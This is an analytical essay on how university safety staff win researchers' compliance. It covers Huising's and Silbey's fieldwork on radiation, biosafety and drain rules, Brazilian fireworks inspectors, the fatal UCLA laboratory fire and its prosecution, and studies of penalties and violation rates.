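Whether this was a success for the health physicists and a failure for the biosafety officers depends on whether the rule did any good. If closed doors prevented exposures, the university lost a useful precaution because of the biosafety officers' poor relationships with researchers. If they did not, researchers were better off without the rule, and the health physicists' charm kept people getting up 40 times a day for nothing. Huising offers no evidence either way. One complaint about the health physicists was that doors had to be closed even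 though the radioisotopes were already locked in the fridge. That sounds like a reasonable objection, but nobody made the health physicists answer it to a manager.

The researcher who complained about closing the doors 40 times a day had also asked whether the university could fit self-closing doors. These might have removed much of the inconvenience without anyone needing to wave at her. An officer who listens only to calm people down can miss a suggestion that would make the rule easier to follow.

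### What happened to 20 complaints

During her fieldwork, Huising recorded seven complaints about the health physicists from the laboratories that the two groups shared, and 13 about the biosafety officers. The health physicists settled all seven within the laboratory. The biosafety officers settled two, and the other 11 reached managers.

Some of the complaints were about much the same thing, which allows a closer comparison than the totals do.

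| Subject of the complaint | About health physicists | About biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Licences take several weeks | Settled in the laboratory | Settled in the laboratory |
| How to dispose of contaminated sharps | Settled in the laboratory | Reached managers, who gave the work to the health physicists |
| Why doors must stay closed | Settled in the laboratory | Reached managers, and the policy changed |
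| How to close down or move a laboratory | Settled in the laboratory | Reached managers, who required a written procedure |

Chance is a poor explanation for the totals. Nine of the 20 complaints stayed in the laboratory. If the group a complaint concerned made no difference, all seven complaints about the health physicists would fall among those nine only about once in 2,150 times. But that calculation assumes the complaints were independent, and they probably were not. Once managers were examining one biosafety procedure, they had reason to welcome complaints about the next. Some of the other 11 complaints also had no real counterpart in radiation work, such as how to deal with mould or whether a laboratory could treat primate blood and pour it down the drain.

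Managers welcomed complaints because they were stuck after the specialists refused to write down what they knew. Huising (2014), in *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes*, calls this a control paradox. To reduce experts' control, managers need the experts to explain the knowledge that control depends on, and experts rarely agree to do so.

A series of what she calls censure episodes broke the deadlock. In each one, people examined a single long-standing practice and relabelled it as a problem because it conflicted with one of the organisation's goals. People could then evaluate and question the practice, and it eventually lost its legitimacy. Most of these practices had been largely successful until then. New roles made this process possible by letting a network of people take part in what would otherwise have been a standoff between managers and experts.

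The door rule went through this sequence. It was enough that the rule inconvenienced researchers and that no regulation required it, and nobody had to show that it had caused harm.

The biosafety officers lost control in two stages. Managers first made them write standard procedures and, in several cases, change their advice to suit conditions in the laboratories. The officers could no longer tailor advice on handling and waste to each laboratory, and they had to reveal how they decided a laboratory's risk level. Because the work was now on paper, other people could then supervise it. Departments began overseeing waste treatment and disposal, and handled licensing, security and laboratory moves. Responsibility for biological sharps went to the health physicists, which the biosafety group took as an insult.

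This was plainly a defeat for the biosafety profession, but it is less clear that it was bad for Eastern. The lab manager with 19 tasks would have welcomed a written procedure, and clear criteria for risk levels let researchers question decisions they think are wrong. The health physicists, by contrast, kept managers from scrutinising their methods at all. Huising advises professionals in bureaucracies to manage their clients closely to keep managers out of their work. She argues that this can protect expert judgement from politics and financial pressure, but it can equally protect poor judgement.

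### Other explanations for the difference

Huising measured complaints and professional autonomy, not injuries or exposures. Her evidence of compliance is mostly what researchers said or agreed to do. The researcher who promised to try to close the door, for example, may have done so only briefly. Huising's own claim is modest, since she writes of compliance achieved "even momentarily or somewhat regularly".

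With only two groups, we also can't tell which of their differences mattered. The health physicists used all three practices on the same visits. Listening alone may have kept complaints away from managers, and the vent filters may have made no difference. The health physicists may also have given clearer instructions. They had a more realistic idea of their own standing, which may have mattered too.

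The materials may also have helped the health physicists. Most radioisotopes are easy to find after a spill, and a health physicist with a Geiger counter can show a sceptical researcher that a container is contaminated. Scientists have understood the main precautions since the Second World War, and radioactive material decays, whereas biological material multiplies and, in extreme cases, its dangers are still emerging. Huising considers the known risks of the two broadly similar and thinks the unknown ones could have strengthened the biosafety officers' claim to authority. But the unknown risks could equally have made the officers' rules look more arbitrary, since precautions are harder to justify when nobody can detect the hazard on the spot.

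The handover of biological sharps offered a partial test of these explanations, because the material and the researchers stayed the same but a different group now collected the waste. If complaints about sharps then stopped reaching managers, that would count against the idea that biological rules are inherently harder to defend. It would not show whether relationships or the extra staff and money made the difference. To separate those effects, a university would have to choose laboratories at random for regular visits from its biosafety officers and compare them with the rest, preferably counting misplaced needles as well as complaints.

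### Do favours buy leniency?

An officer who trades favours with the people he inspects may become reluctant to enforce the rules. A professor who felt betrayed could stop giving the health physicists information, make their visits unpleasant or complain to a manager. The researcher is supposed to owe the officer, but after a few years of exchanging favours it may be hard to say who owes whom.

Burawoy mentions a no-smoking rule at the gypsum plant that people observed only when the safety inspector visited. According to a summary of Gouldner's work in Talking About Organizations' podcast episode *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, neither managers nor workers accepted rules of this kind, usually because someone higher up had imposed them. Managers and workers at the plant had agreed on other safety rules together, and they took those seriously. Leniency about one rule therefore need not spread to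 the rest, although managers and workers may be wrong about which rules matter.

Huising's main answer is that the health physicists rarely adapted rules or practices. Her cases support this. The health physicist at the biology meeting insisted on his two days without radioactive work, the laboratory with the needle had to sort its own sharps, and nobody got an exemption from the door rule. Huising also spent months with the group and would probably have noticed if it routinely waived serious requirements. But she gives no count of exceptions, and she selected her cases to illustrate how the health physicists won compliance.

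The complaint results cannot show whether health physicists persuaded researchers or gave in to them. All seven complaints were settled in the laboratory, but if a health physicist had quietly let a laboratory off, the researchers would also have been happy and no complaint would have reached a manager.

An independent inspector could provide better evidence by making unannounced visits to laboratories that had received large favours and to similar ones that had not, then comparing the violations in each with those the health physicists had noticed. If the favoured laboratories had more unsecured isotopes or contaminated benches that nobody had challenged, the favours would be making the health physicists lenient. It would also help to follow one laboratory over time, such as that of the professor who borrowed the basement space. His health physicist should have been just as quick to correct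 a loose needle after the loan as before it.

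## Turning a vague rule into an instruction laboratories can follow

Eastern's health physicists knew what they wanted researchers to do with a needle or a door, but had trouble getting them to do it. When scientists asked what a rule required, the EHS coordinators, who were generalists in the academic departments, often could not get a usable answer from either the rule or the specialists.

### How much of a corridor has to be clear?

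City regulations required Eastern to keep exits and main corridors free of obstruction. They also let the building inspector order the removal of anything he believed would hinder an evacuation or the fire department, so whether a corridor complied depended partly on who inspected it.

Bicycles, desks, copiers, freezers and centrifuges lined Eastern's corridors, along with shelves of experiments in progress. Laboratories were short of space, and moving everything out would have disrupted the research.

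Scientists wanted to know what they could leave in the corridors, so one coordinator asked the safety specialist how much clearance a corridor needed. "It's a real number," the coordinator said. "People call me and ask for it." The specialist would not give him a number. He had no general rule and judged each corridor from experience, taking into account the people who worked there, what they were doing, the building and sometimes the city block.

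The specialist had a point, because a freezer in a wide corridor with an exit at each end is less dangerous than the same freezer in a narrow dead end. But case-by-case advice requires an expert who is available whenever somebody buys a freezer. Under the new management system, the specialists were distant from daily practice, and the coordinators took the phone calls.

The question was urgent because a city inspector had recently "dumped" a building, sending everyone out until he was satisfied with the corridors. Many of Eastern's laboratories ran day and night all year, and an unplanned interruption could destroy an experiment. Scientists begged the coordinators to find out what would pass.

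The coordinators also worried about their credibility. A department administrator observed that they lost face whenever they could not answer a question. The documents the specialists had helped write were of little use. One requirement read, "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?" Nobody had defined appropriate storage, or said whether a chemical counted as "not in use" after five minutes or only after several hours.

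Huising and Silbey do not report what clearance the coordinators settled on. They instead follow a question about laboratory sinks from start to finish.

### What can go down the drain?

A researcher asked one of the coordinators which liquids could go down the sink and which the hazardous-waste contractor had to collect. Huising and Silbey use the long investigation that followed to illustrate four practices. The coordinators compared notes ("narrating the gap"), asked anyone who might know ("inquiring without constraint"), fitted the answers together ("integrating pluralistic accounts") and agreed on a rule that people could follow ("crafting pragmatic accommodations"). The two sociologists identified these practices by comparing how the coordinators had resolved different compliance questions, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

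Narrating the gap means talking with colleagues about where the rules and the work don't match. The coordinators could do this regularly because a senior administrator had brought them together a few months after they started. He set no agenda and expected them to support one another and complain about PIs in confidence. Within half an hour they were exchanging information about compliance instead, and they kept doing so every week for several years.

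At one of these meetings, a coordinator said they had heard a lot of conflicting stories about drains. A biohazard specialist called Joe had told another coordinator to use bleach to sterilise everything to do with animals. He had added that the blood of certain species could go down the drain but bleach could not. A researcher who followed this advice could not pour the blood down the drain, because it would contain bleach.

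The coordinator who had mentioned the conflicting stories warned that Joe was reliable on biosafety but tended to overlook EPA regulations and the rules on sewers and waste. Each specialist could be right about his own field and still give bad advice about a sink, because a sink falls under several fields. A coordinator working alone might have accepted Joe's answer or assumed that the confusion was limited to one laboratory.

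The coordinators then turned to anyone who might know part of the answer, whatever their job. Huising and Silbey call this inquiring without constraint.

| Where the coordinators asked or looked | What they learned |
|---|---|
| A biohazard specialist | Non-human waste could not go down the drain |
| A coordinator's spouse | A 10% bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood |
| The laboratories | Researchers soaked blood in bleach for anything from one to 30 minutes |
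| A university training course | Technically, even coffee was too acidic for the drain |
| Scientists who used fume hoods | They believed that the small sinks in the hoods drained into a treatment system |
| The facilities department and building plans | Where the waste water went, and which treatment tanks were still there |

A group of generalists at one university pieced these figures together in the 2000s. A laboratory today should follow its own institution's current rules instead.

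After searching the web and going back to several specialists, the coordinators decided that blood should soak in bleach for 20 minutes. They were less sure about the bleach itself. One said that a liquid was acceptable if its pH was between 5 and 10, but when another asked for the pH of a 10% bleach solution, nobody at the meeting knew.

Asking a spouse is a reasonable way to get a lead, if somebody checks it. Huising and Silbey do not explain why the group chose 20 minutes over 30. The choice mattered more than it would have in a single laboratory, because once the coordinators told every department the same thing, any mistake would reach all of them.

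The investigation grew when a coordinator noticed that many of the fume hoods for biological work had small sinks. Some scientists were pouring chemical waste into these sinks. They said the liquid went to a system that purified it before it reached the sewer, a belief one coordinator described as "alchemy in the basement". The coordinators had never heard of such a system. If it did not exist, chemicals that EPA regulations required the scientists to collect in labelled containers were going into the sewer.

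The specialists knew which buildings had treatment facilities but were reluctant to discuss the plumbing, which they said was outside their expertise. One coordinator had got to know somebody in the facilities department and used this connection to find out where the waste water went.

### How advice for one building spread to others

No single person knew the whole history of the drains. The coordinators put it together from conversations with scientists, facilities managers and specialists, and from the buildings' blueprints. Huising and Silbey call this integrating pluralistic accounts.

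Some of the university's drains did treat waste. Long ago, the university had equipped one building to treat its waste water, so people there could pour more down the sink. In the 1960s it put up a series of buildings with tanks of limestone chips, which neutralise acid, and connected the drains of some older buildings to those tanks. Over the next 40 years, renovators disconnected some of the older buildings and removed some of the tanks to make room for other things. They also fitted five-gallon tanks under the sinks in some laboratories on some floors of some buildings.

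The remaining tanks could neutralise acids, but biological material might interfere with them. They also required permits, and it was unclear whether anyone had established the legal status of the tanks, which were by then 45 years old.

The specialists had accounted for these differences when they advised laboratories. They might tell a scientist in a building with a tank that acid could go down the drain and tell the scientist's colleague across the street that it could not, and both answers could be correct. But the specialists gave the instruction without the reason, as experts often do, so the scientist in the first building had no way of knowing that it depended on a tank.

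The trouble began when scientists moved to new laboratories and took their habits with them. The new laboratories looked much like the old ones, and the scientists could not tell from the sink that the tank was missing. Older scientists also taught the practice to younger ones when showing them how things worked at Eastern. Huising and Silbey compare the way it spread to a virus spreading. A researcher could therefore pour acid into an untreated drain while believing that she was following the safety office's advice.

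The specialists could have added the reason in one sentence. If they had told the scientist that acid could go down this drain because a tank in the basement neutralised it, she would have had a reason to ask about the tank when she moved. She might still have forgotten, and her students might have passed on the permission without the explanation. But somebody could have noticed the mistake without reconstructing 40 years of plumbing history.

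The specialists hadn't needed to write any of this down while they visited the laboratories themselves, because they could correct the advice when a laboratory moved. Unwritten knowledge like this, including the health physicists' verbal dossiers on laboratories, works well as long as the people who hold it stay in touch with the laboratories. Eastern's reorganisation had weakened that contact.

### The sticker above the sink

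The coordinators concluded that the drains were too complicated and unreliable for laboratories to follow different rules in different buildings. They wanted one standard message, which they could adjust with the scientists where conditions differed, such as in a laboratory whose hoods actually had purifying drains. Huising and Silbey call this crafting a pragmatic accommodation.

To write that message, the coordinators had to separate what the regulations required from the specialists' own preferences and precautions. They also worked out a rationale for each practice so every coordinator could give scientists the same explanation.

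The result was an 8-by-11-inch sticker above laboratory sinks across the university. It lists 11 categories of substances that can go down the drain. Researchers have to bottle everything else for a waste contractor.

The specialists argued vigorously against a standard document. They said that no single rule could suit every laboratory and that the document would not meet the highest standards of compliance. It would also create more waste, because a list that is safe for a building without a tank forces people in a building with one to bottle liquids they could have poured away.

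The coordinators agreed that the sticker was imprecise. They could have customised it to reduce the amount of waste, but they thought a simple, conservative list would raise baseline compliance across the university. A few laboratories would bottle more than they needed to, but many others would stop pouring away things they shouldn't.

The coordinators had the better argument, given the state of the drains. Customised rules are more accurate only if researchers know whether their building's tank is still connected and what it can handle. A list of permitted substances is also safer than a list of banned ones, because a researcher who can't find a new liquid on the sticker will bottle it, whereas she might pour it down the drain if the sticker listed only banned substances.

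The specialists' worry about waste was still serious, because somebody has to pay the contractor and a researcher who thinks a rule is excessive may ignore it when nobody is looking. The higher baseline is only what the coordinators expected, since Huising and Silbey give no measurements of what went down the drains before and after the sticker.

Local exceptions could also bring back the original problem. If a coordinator lets one laboratory use its purifying drain, the laboratory may assume the permission still applies after it moves. A second label on that sink, naming the tank it drains into, would help prevent this because the label would stay with the sink.

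The coordinators got the answer through their contacts, but they lacked the formal authority to put up the sticker themselves. They lobbied administrators and the central EHS office to adopt their recommendations, and the university made the specialists write the standard documents despite their objections.

### Silbey's "sociological citizen"

*The sociological citizen* (Silbey, 2011) uses its title as a name for people who practise relational regulation, whether or not they know any sociology. A sociological citizen sees her job as part of a larger web and the organisation as the outcome of other people's decisions, mistakes and improvisation, which makes it easier to believe that she can change it. The work on Eastern's drains fits this description rather well.

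Silbey contrasts this with the more common habit of doing one's own job and rarely thinking about how it affects other people's. A coordinator with that habit might have reported the conflicting advice about blood to the EHS office and waited for a reply. The coordinators at Eastern instead went looking for the pipes. Silbey observes that sociological citizens generally do such things without asking permission.

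She acknowledges that people can misuse the same skills, since drug dealers and criminal conspirators also rely on contacts and go outside official channels. She responds that sociological citizens work among colleagues who do the same job differently, and that each approach limits the excesses of the other.

Rodrigo Canales's microfinance research provides some evidence for this. *Weaving Straw into Gold* reports that branches received their loan officers by random assignment, which makes it less likely that the mixed branches did best simply because they had attracted better staff. Canales attributes the result to local credit committees, where officers with different styles had to justify their decisions to one another. At Eastern, the specialists similarly made the coordinators defend the sticker.

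Silbey's examples come from unconnected research projects, and she says they cannot show how common sociological citizens are. The researchers noticed these people partly because they seemed to do their jobs better than others, so the examples also give little evidence of how often the same approach fails. The least encouraging example is Fiona Haines's study of counterterrorism at seaports and airports, where officials adapted to limited resources partly by narrowing their goals.

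### Labour inspectors in a Brazilian fireworks town

Officials in Brazil adapted rules when lives were clearly at stake. *Promoting sustainable compliance* (Pires, 2008) describes labour inspectors who dealt with about 100 fireworks firms in and around Santo Antônio do Monte, Minas Gerais. Factory explosions killed an average of six people a year. When the inspectors arrived in 1998, every firm was breaking the health and safety rules, and many people regarded the deaths as an unfortunate part of the trade. Almost every factory had small images of saints on the wall where the most dangerous stages of production took place.

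The inspectors began by fining firms across the whole area and threatening criminal lawsuits. Owners disputed individual requirements, and some of their objections were good. The rules required signs showing evacuation routes, but an owner pointed out that people fleeing an explosion stampede and don't look for signs. The rules also required special anti-static boots that nobody sold in Brazil.

The inspectors reconsidered or postponed some of these requirements. In return, about 90% of the firms signed an agreement with a timetable for basic safety measures, longer deadlines for smaller firms, and heavier penalties for breaking it. A government chemical engineer helped the firms replace one explosive ingredient with a safer one. By 2005, deaths had fallen to an average of one a year.

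The inspectors worked much as Eastern's coordinators did. They learned how people worked, dropped requirements that did little good in that setting, and kept pressing for changes that would prevent accidents. But the inspectors could also impose fines, which the coordinators could not, and the owners started to negotiate only after the inspectors fined them.

Pires compared 24 interventions by Brazilian inspectors, drawing on 93 interviews. In ten of them, firms began complying in ways they could sustain without losing business. In the successful cases he examined most closely, inspectors had combined penalties with practical help. In another fireworks town, Santo Antônio de Jesus, inspectors offered only training and advice, and accidents fell very little.

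The comparison between the two towns is imperfect because production in Santo Antônio de Jesus took place in small, informal household workshops, where inspectors struggled to identify anyone to fine. Those workshops may also have been harder to make safe. Still, the fall in deaths is more direct evidence about safety than anything in the story of Eastern's sticker.

### Three conditions for this kind of work

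Huising and Silbey consider three conditions necessary, but not sufficient, for coordinators to work this way: credible outside inspection, unscheduled time and loose supervision.

Outside inspections gave scientists a reason to care about what a rule required. After the city emptied a building, the coordinators didn't have to persuade anyone that corridors mattered. Inspections also limited how far the coordinators could bend a rule, because they might have to defend the result to an inspector. The EPA, the city, and the state all inspected Eastern, and their requirements were not entirely consistent, so the coordinators had to find practices that satisfied all three.

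Huising and Silbey argue that self-regulation fails when it depends entirely on the goodwill of the people regulating themselves. They add that the coordinators' informal arrangements got their legitimacy from formal law. Without the waste regulations, a coordinator would have had no legitimate reason to ask a professor what he poured down his sink.

The coordinators could investigate because they had unscheduled time. Nobody would have set aside time to trace pipes before knowing that the pipes were the problem. The system's manual devoted half a page to the coordinators' responsibilities, but only three had fixed times: a yearly meeting with the safety representatives of their department's laboratories, two inspections of each laboratory a year and a monthly university-wide meeting. They also had to co-chair departmental safety committees, most of which met once a semester at best. This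 left them free to visit other departments' laboratories, search the archives and talk to facilities staff.

Huising and Silbey call loose supervision "macromanagement". The coordinators' superiors rarely monitored them and left them to work out the details of the job. They could seek advice from hospitals, businesses, government agencies and other universities without going through a chain of command. Because they belonged to academic departments, they could argue with the leaders of the EHS office, and often did. They deferred more to professors, and Huising and Silbey never saw them go over the EHS leaders' heads to the university's senior administrators.

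*Beyond the fear of discretion* (Pires, 2011) supports the idea that supervision matters. It found that two approaches to managing Brazilian inspectors led to considerably different inspection strategies and results, partly because they gave inspectors different incentives. Brazil's labour ministry offers a possible compromise. It uses a computer system to assess inspectors against compliance targets but leaves them considerable freedom over how to meet them. Eastern's coordinators had that freedom but little assessment until the EPA returned.

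The fieldwork at Eastern can't show that all three conditions are necessary, because the coordinators there had all of them. To test this, researchers would need to study a university where one condition was missing. But the fieldwork shows that the conditions are not sufficient. Some coordinators stayed on the edge of the group and a few never joined it, although they had the same job and freedom. Several of those who never joined left within months.

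### Why senior managers missed the collective work

Senior administrators described some coordinators as technically strong, creative, personable and productive, and treated these as personal qualities. According to Huising and Silbey, the coordinators who stood out were the ones at the centre of the group, and much of what looked like individual skill came from what the group had learned together.

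The mistake was easy to make because a scientist who asked about blood and got a quick, confident answer saw one competent coordinator and none of the meetings behind the answer. The management system did not record the collaboration either. Even the coordinators never discussed it as a way of working, because they had started working together out of frustration and carried on.

Huising and Silbey may give the group slightly too much credit. Able and sociable people are more likely to end up at the centre of a network, so the administrators could have been right about the individuals and still missed the importance of the meetings. The fieldwork cannot separate the effect of the individuals' personal qualities from the effect of the meetings.

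An administrator who mistakenly thinks that success depends on talented individuals will try to hire more of them, and may see an open-ended weekly meeting as a waste of their time. Without the meeting, a new coordinator would have to work out what to do about the drains alone. Even while the group at Eastern was meeting, newcomers did not automatically join it.

### Outside inspection and safety staffing in 2025 and 2026

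In 2025 and 2026, federal workplace inspection in the United States came under pressure, and research universities lost money and staff. Either change could weaken the conditions that helped Eastern's coordinators. The available evidence is mostly about employers or universities in general, so it applies only indirectly to laboratory safety offices.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the main federal workplace inspectorate. Occupational Health & Safety's *National COSH Names Annual Dirty Dozen Employers* (April 2026) covered a report in which campaigners described rising workplace deaths and declining federal enforcement. A campaign group has an interest in publicizing such a decline, but other reports point in a similar direction.

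Federal OSHA did not adjust its penalties for inflation in 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (2026). If there is any inflation, the same fine costs an employer slightly less in real terms. In June, the Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 budget that would cut funding for worker protection agencies, according to Poydock and Ayon (2026), who oppose the cuts in *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies*. The committee's approval does not make the budget law.

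Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) describes a November report that found that injury data from employers was missing. Without this data, OSHA will find it harder to choose which workplaces to inspect. The inspector general also identified nearly 500 OSHA inspections that the law may have barred.

The government fired hundreds of staff at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) in spring 2025 and rehired them on January 13, 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS reinstates employees at gutted worker safety agency NIOSH*. NIOSH does research and does not enforce the rules, so the firings removed no inspectors. They could still have affected safety officers who rely on its research for advice about hazards.

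OSHA is only one of the bodies that might inspect a university laboratory. It does not directly cover employees of state universities, although some states run their own programmes that do. At Eastern, the visits that mattered most came from the EPA and the city's building inspectors, and cuts at OSHA would not have stopped a city inspector from emptying a building. A safety office can better judge whether its outside inspection remains credible by counting the visits it has received from each agency than by following the federal budget.

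The evidence of pressure on university staff is clearer. Ithaka S+R's *Federal Funding Cuts and Research Universities* (October 2025) introduced a tracker of the cuts' effects on people who conduct and administer research, and described the layoffs then happening as probably the first wave. Johns Hopkins University's federal research grants fell by about half a billion dollars in 2025 and kept falling in 2026. Higher Ed Dive reported that the university then cut jobs, mostly in administration. A spokesperson said that as federally funded research shrinks, "the infrastructure around it must change in parallel."

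A safety office is part of that infrastructure, but the reported cuts at Johns Hopkins do not show that its safety office lost staff. Fewer grants may also mean fewer experiments to oversee. Coordinators will have less time to investigate only if the university cuts their jobs faster than their workload falls.

Such a loss would be hard to see in the records. Suppose a university has four coordinators, each working 1,800 hours a year and responsible for 50 laboratories, and an inspection takes two hours including paperwork. Inspecting every laboratory twice a year takes each coordinator 200 hours, and scheduled meetings take perhaps another 27. That leaves about 31 hours a year per laboratory for everything else. If the university keeps only one coordinator, inspections take 800 hours and meetings perhaps 36. The remaining coordinator can still complete every scheduled task, but has less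 than five hours a year per laboratory to answer questions, follow up problems and find out where the drains go.

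## Dealing with a senior scientist who ignores the safety office

The coordinators' methods work only if somebody in the laboratory is willing to act on what the coordinators say. Sometimes the head of a laboratory receives a clear list of problems and leaves most of them unfixed for weeks. The best-known American case happened in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

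### The inspection before the UCLA fire

On 30 October 2008, UCLA safety staff inspected the laboratory of Patrick Harran, a professor of organic chemistry who had recently moved from Texas and was working in crowded temporary rooms. The chemical safety officer, Michael Wheatley, sent him a report on 5 November. In *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, Huising and Silbey (2013) count 31 findings in the report. Most were problems such as missing signs, poorly labelled waste and absent first-aid kits. But the inspectors also found people working without lab coats, and more flammable and reactive chemicals than the limits allowed.

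Wheatley wrote in *Email exchange between Harran and Wheatley* (2008) that a colleague had corrected some deficiencies on the spot. He asked to schedule a meeting and copied the message to three addresses in the chemistry department, so people there besides Harran had the report.

Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, started work in the laboratory on 13 October. On 29 December she was using a plastic syringe to transfer t-butyl lithium, a liquid that ignites in air, when the syringe came apart. She was wearing a synthetic sweater and no lab coat. The fire burned 43% of her body, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*, and she died 18 days later.

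The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized* reported that most of the problems found in the October inspection remained on the day of the fire. Basbug and colleagues add that the safety staff had not followed up to check that the laboratory fixed them. The fire came 60 days after the inspection, and on a twice-yearly schedule like Eastern's, the next inspection would have come about four months after the fire.

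Nobody can be sure that a second visit would have saved Sangji. A lab coat would not have stopped the syringe from coming apart, and Huising and Silbey wrote in 2013 that nobody knew why it did. But California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, found that missing coats were a factor in both this fire and one at UCLA the year before. In the earlier fire, burning ethanol melted a graduate student's polyester shirt and injured his chest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*.

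### How the criminal case ended

UCLA paid $31,875 in state fines over the fire, LAist reported. Cal/OSHA investigators concluded that Harran had "simply disregarded the open and obvious dangers". Harran and UCLA maintained that Sangji was an experienced chemist who had been trained in the procedure and chose not to wear protective gear.

On 27 December 2011, the Los Angeles County district attorney filed felony charges against Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA professor and UC regents charged in staff member's death* (2011) listed three counts each of wilfully violating health and safety standards, though later reports listed four against Harran. The Associated Press's *Settlement in case of UCLA chemist in fatal fire* reported that he faced up to four and a half years in prison.

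The district attorney dropped the charges against the Regents in July 2012. In return, the Regents agreed to improve safety and fund a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. The Daily Bruin (2012) reported that a UCLA vice chancellor called her death "a tragedy but not a crime".

Harran reached a deferred-prosecution agreement in June 2014. The court would dismiss the charges after five years if he met its terms. These included 800 hours of community service at UCLA's hospitals, summer chemistry teaching for inner-city students and a $10,000 payment to a burn centre. On 6 September 2018, a judge found that he had met all the terms and dismissed the case nine months early, over the prosecutors' objection, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. The case never went to trial, so it was never determined whether Harran had committed a crime.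 Sangji's sister told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that the family learned of the decision five days later and had planned to speak at the final hearing.

UCLA doubled its laboratory inspections in the year after the fire, and the prosecution later alarmed universities across the country. But the charges came three years after Sangji's death. An officer who needs a professor to fix a problem this week cannot wait for a district attorney, so the university needs its own penalties.

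### How Eastern University wrote its penalties

Eastern's consent decree required it to describe the potential consequences of departing from its safety procedures. In the first year the university produced a two-page guideline that hardly anybody debated. The final version, the "Corrective Actions and Consequences Framework", was twelve pages long and took hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, the university's attorney, the EHS staff, and the faculty and laboratory managers.

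Much of the extra length was qualifications and lists of who was responsible for what. The three grades of incident stayed almost the same throughout.

| Grade | What counts | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An isolated, unintentional lapse that causes no harm and poses no immediate risk | A discussion or oral warning; help from the coordinator or department safety committee; retraining or a new protocol |
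| Moderately serious | A limited pattern of unintentional lapses, or one incident that poses a moderate immediate risk but does no significant harm | An oral or written warning; peer review; a written plan and follow-up inspection; suspension of the activity until there is a plan |
| Very serious | A persistent or extensive failure, or one incident that is intentional, does significant harm or poses a significant immediate risk | An appearance before a university committee; loss of access to regulated materials; suspension of funds; closure of the laboratory; dismissal |

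These penalties are strong on paper, but it is hard to decide which grade applies. Huising and Silbey mention forgetting a lab coat as a mistake the committee expected to treat as minor. That makes sense for someone pipetting salt water, but the same lapse can be fatal for someone using a syringe of t-butyl lithium. The framework left the grading to each department's safety committee, which was to build its own "common law" from past cases, and stated that no incident carried a mandatory sentence.

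Faculty members had reasons to want this discretion. One professor warned against becoming "hygiene police", because some students in his laboratory had received complaints about clutter that posed no hazard. But discretion works badly without records, and the framework required no written record of minor incidents. The database also left out the weekly checks by each laboratory's own safety representative. A committee member named Frank pointed out that one person could get five oral warnings from five people for the same problem, and nobody would know it was a repeat offence. Private correction had worked well for the health physicists, but it has the same weakness when a laboratory doesn't change.

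The negotiations nearly collapsed after the university's lead attorney edited the committee's finished draft, mostly for grammar. Members were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long time, and they asked for full minutes and recorded votes before they would continue. A university that waits until it has a defiant professor before writing its penalties will probably have the same arguments, with that professor's friends taking part.

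### The "don't bother me" ladder

At one meeting, a facilities coordinator from a large research centre described, half in jest, how he thought a complaint would move through the system:

1. The laboratory's safety representative talks to the person causing the problem.
2. If that person isn't receptive, the representative goes to the PI, who talks to the person.
3. If the PI says "don't bother me", the representative goes to the EHS coordinator, who tries the PI again.
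4. If the PI still says "don't bother me", the coordinator and the representative go to the department head, who tries the PI.
5. If the PI says "don't bother me" once more, the department head goes to the department's EHS committee, which is "all powerful".

Huising and Silbey read the last phrase as ironic. Most committee members were faculty who, like the PI, did not want to be bothered. Enforcement at the lowest level is not much better, because the safety representative is usually a student, postdoc or technician who has to complain to the person who controls their career.

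The university's attorney insisted that principal investigators had to accept responsibility, but she did not want to prescribe how they ran their laboratories. She also acknowledged that nobody was going to tell some professors what to do, and said their departments had to do what these professors left undone.

The head of radiation protection recalled only three cases going beyond the department to the university-wide committee in more than 25 years. In one, about 18 months before the meeting, a scientist had intentionally broken the rules and "foolishly put it in an email". The case went to the president, who recommended dismissal. So few cases could mean that lower-level pressure nearly always worked, or that most serious cases never got that far. The email suggests that unusually good evidence helped.

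Huising and Silbey conclude that Eastern set out to make faculty accountable and ended up with a system that shielded them from consequences. The coordinators, safety representatives and specialists around each difficult professor noticed problems and dealt with them, so the laboratory became safer without the professor having to change. Before the audit that would decide whether Eastern had met the consent decree, the EHS staff held a practice audit and chose "bad actors" for the interviews, partly to reduce the chance that the real auditors would pick them. The successful audit is therefore weaker evidence about the worst laboratories.

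The shielding argument rests mainly on notes from the system's design meetings. Huising and Silbey say that Eastern did achieve high standards this way, but their article gives no injury or violation rates to support this. They also report that, to the scientists, the staff seemed to be the ones saying "don't bother me". Many of the recurring findings concerned broken fume-hood sashes, faulty eyewash stations and a lack of space. The PI was formally responsible for these but had to wait for a facilities office that was notoriously behind in its work.

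### Do powerful scientists have more violations?

Basbug and colleagues used inspection records to test whether a PI's standing affects compliance. They studied 236 laboratories in nine departments of one university, 182 run by tenured PIs and 54 by untenured PIs. Each laboratory kept the same inspection team throughout, and all the coordinators used the same form, so changes of inspector or form cannot explain the results.

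The outcome was the number of violations inspectors recorded, from untidiness to a faulty fume hood. The average was 6.6 per laboratory per year. Basbug and colleagues measured status by tenure and power by annual research funding. Their fuller models also controlled for the PI's background and publications, the number of people in the laboratory, the department and the year.

| Comparison | Difference in violations per year | Statistical strength |
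|---|---|---|
| Tenured and untenured PIs, with no controls | 2.3 more for tenured | p < 0.01 |
| The same, with controls | 2.9 more for tenured | p < 0.05 |
| The same, with funding added | 0.8 fewer for tenured | Not distinguishable from zero |
| A PI with twice as much funding, with controls | About 0.5 more | p < 0.05 |
| One laboratory when its own funding doubles | About 0.6 more | p < 0.10 |
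| One laboratory when its funding is in the top 5% instead of the bottom half | 5.6 more | p < 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference existed. The two figures for doubled funding were converted from the logarithmic scale in the original analysis.

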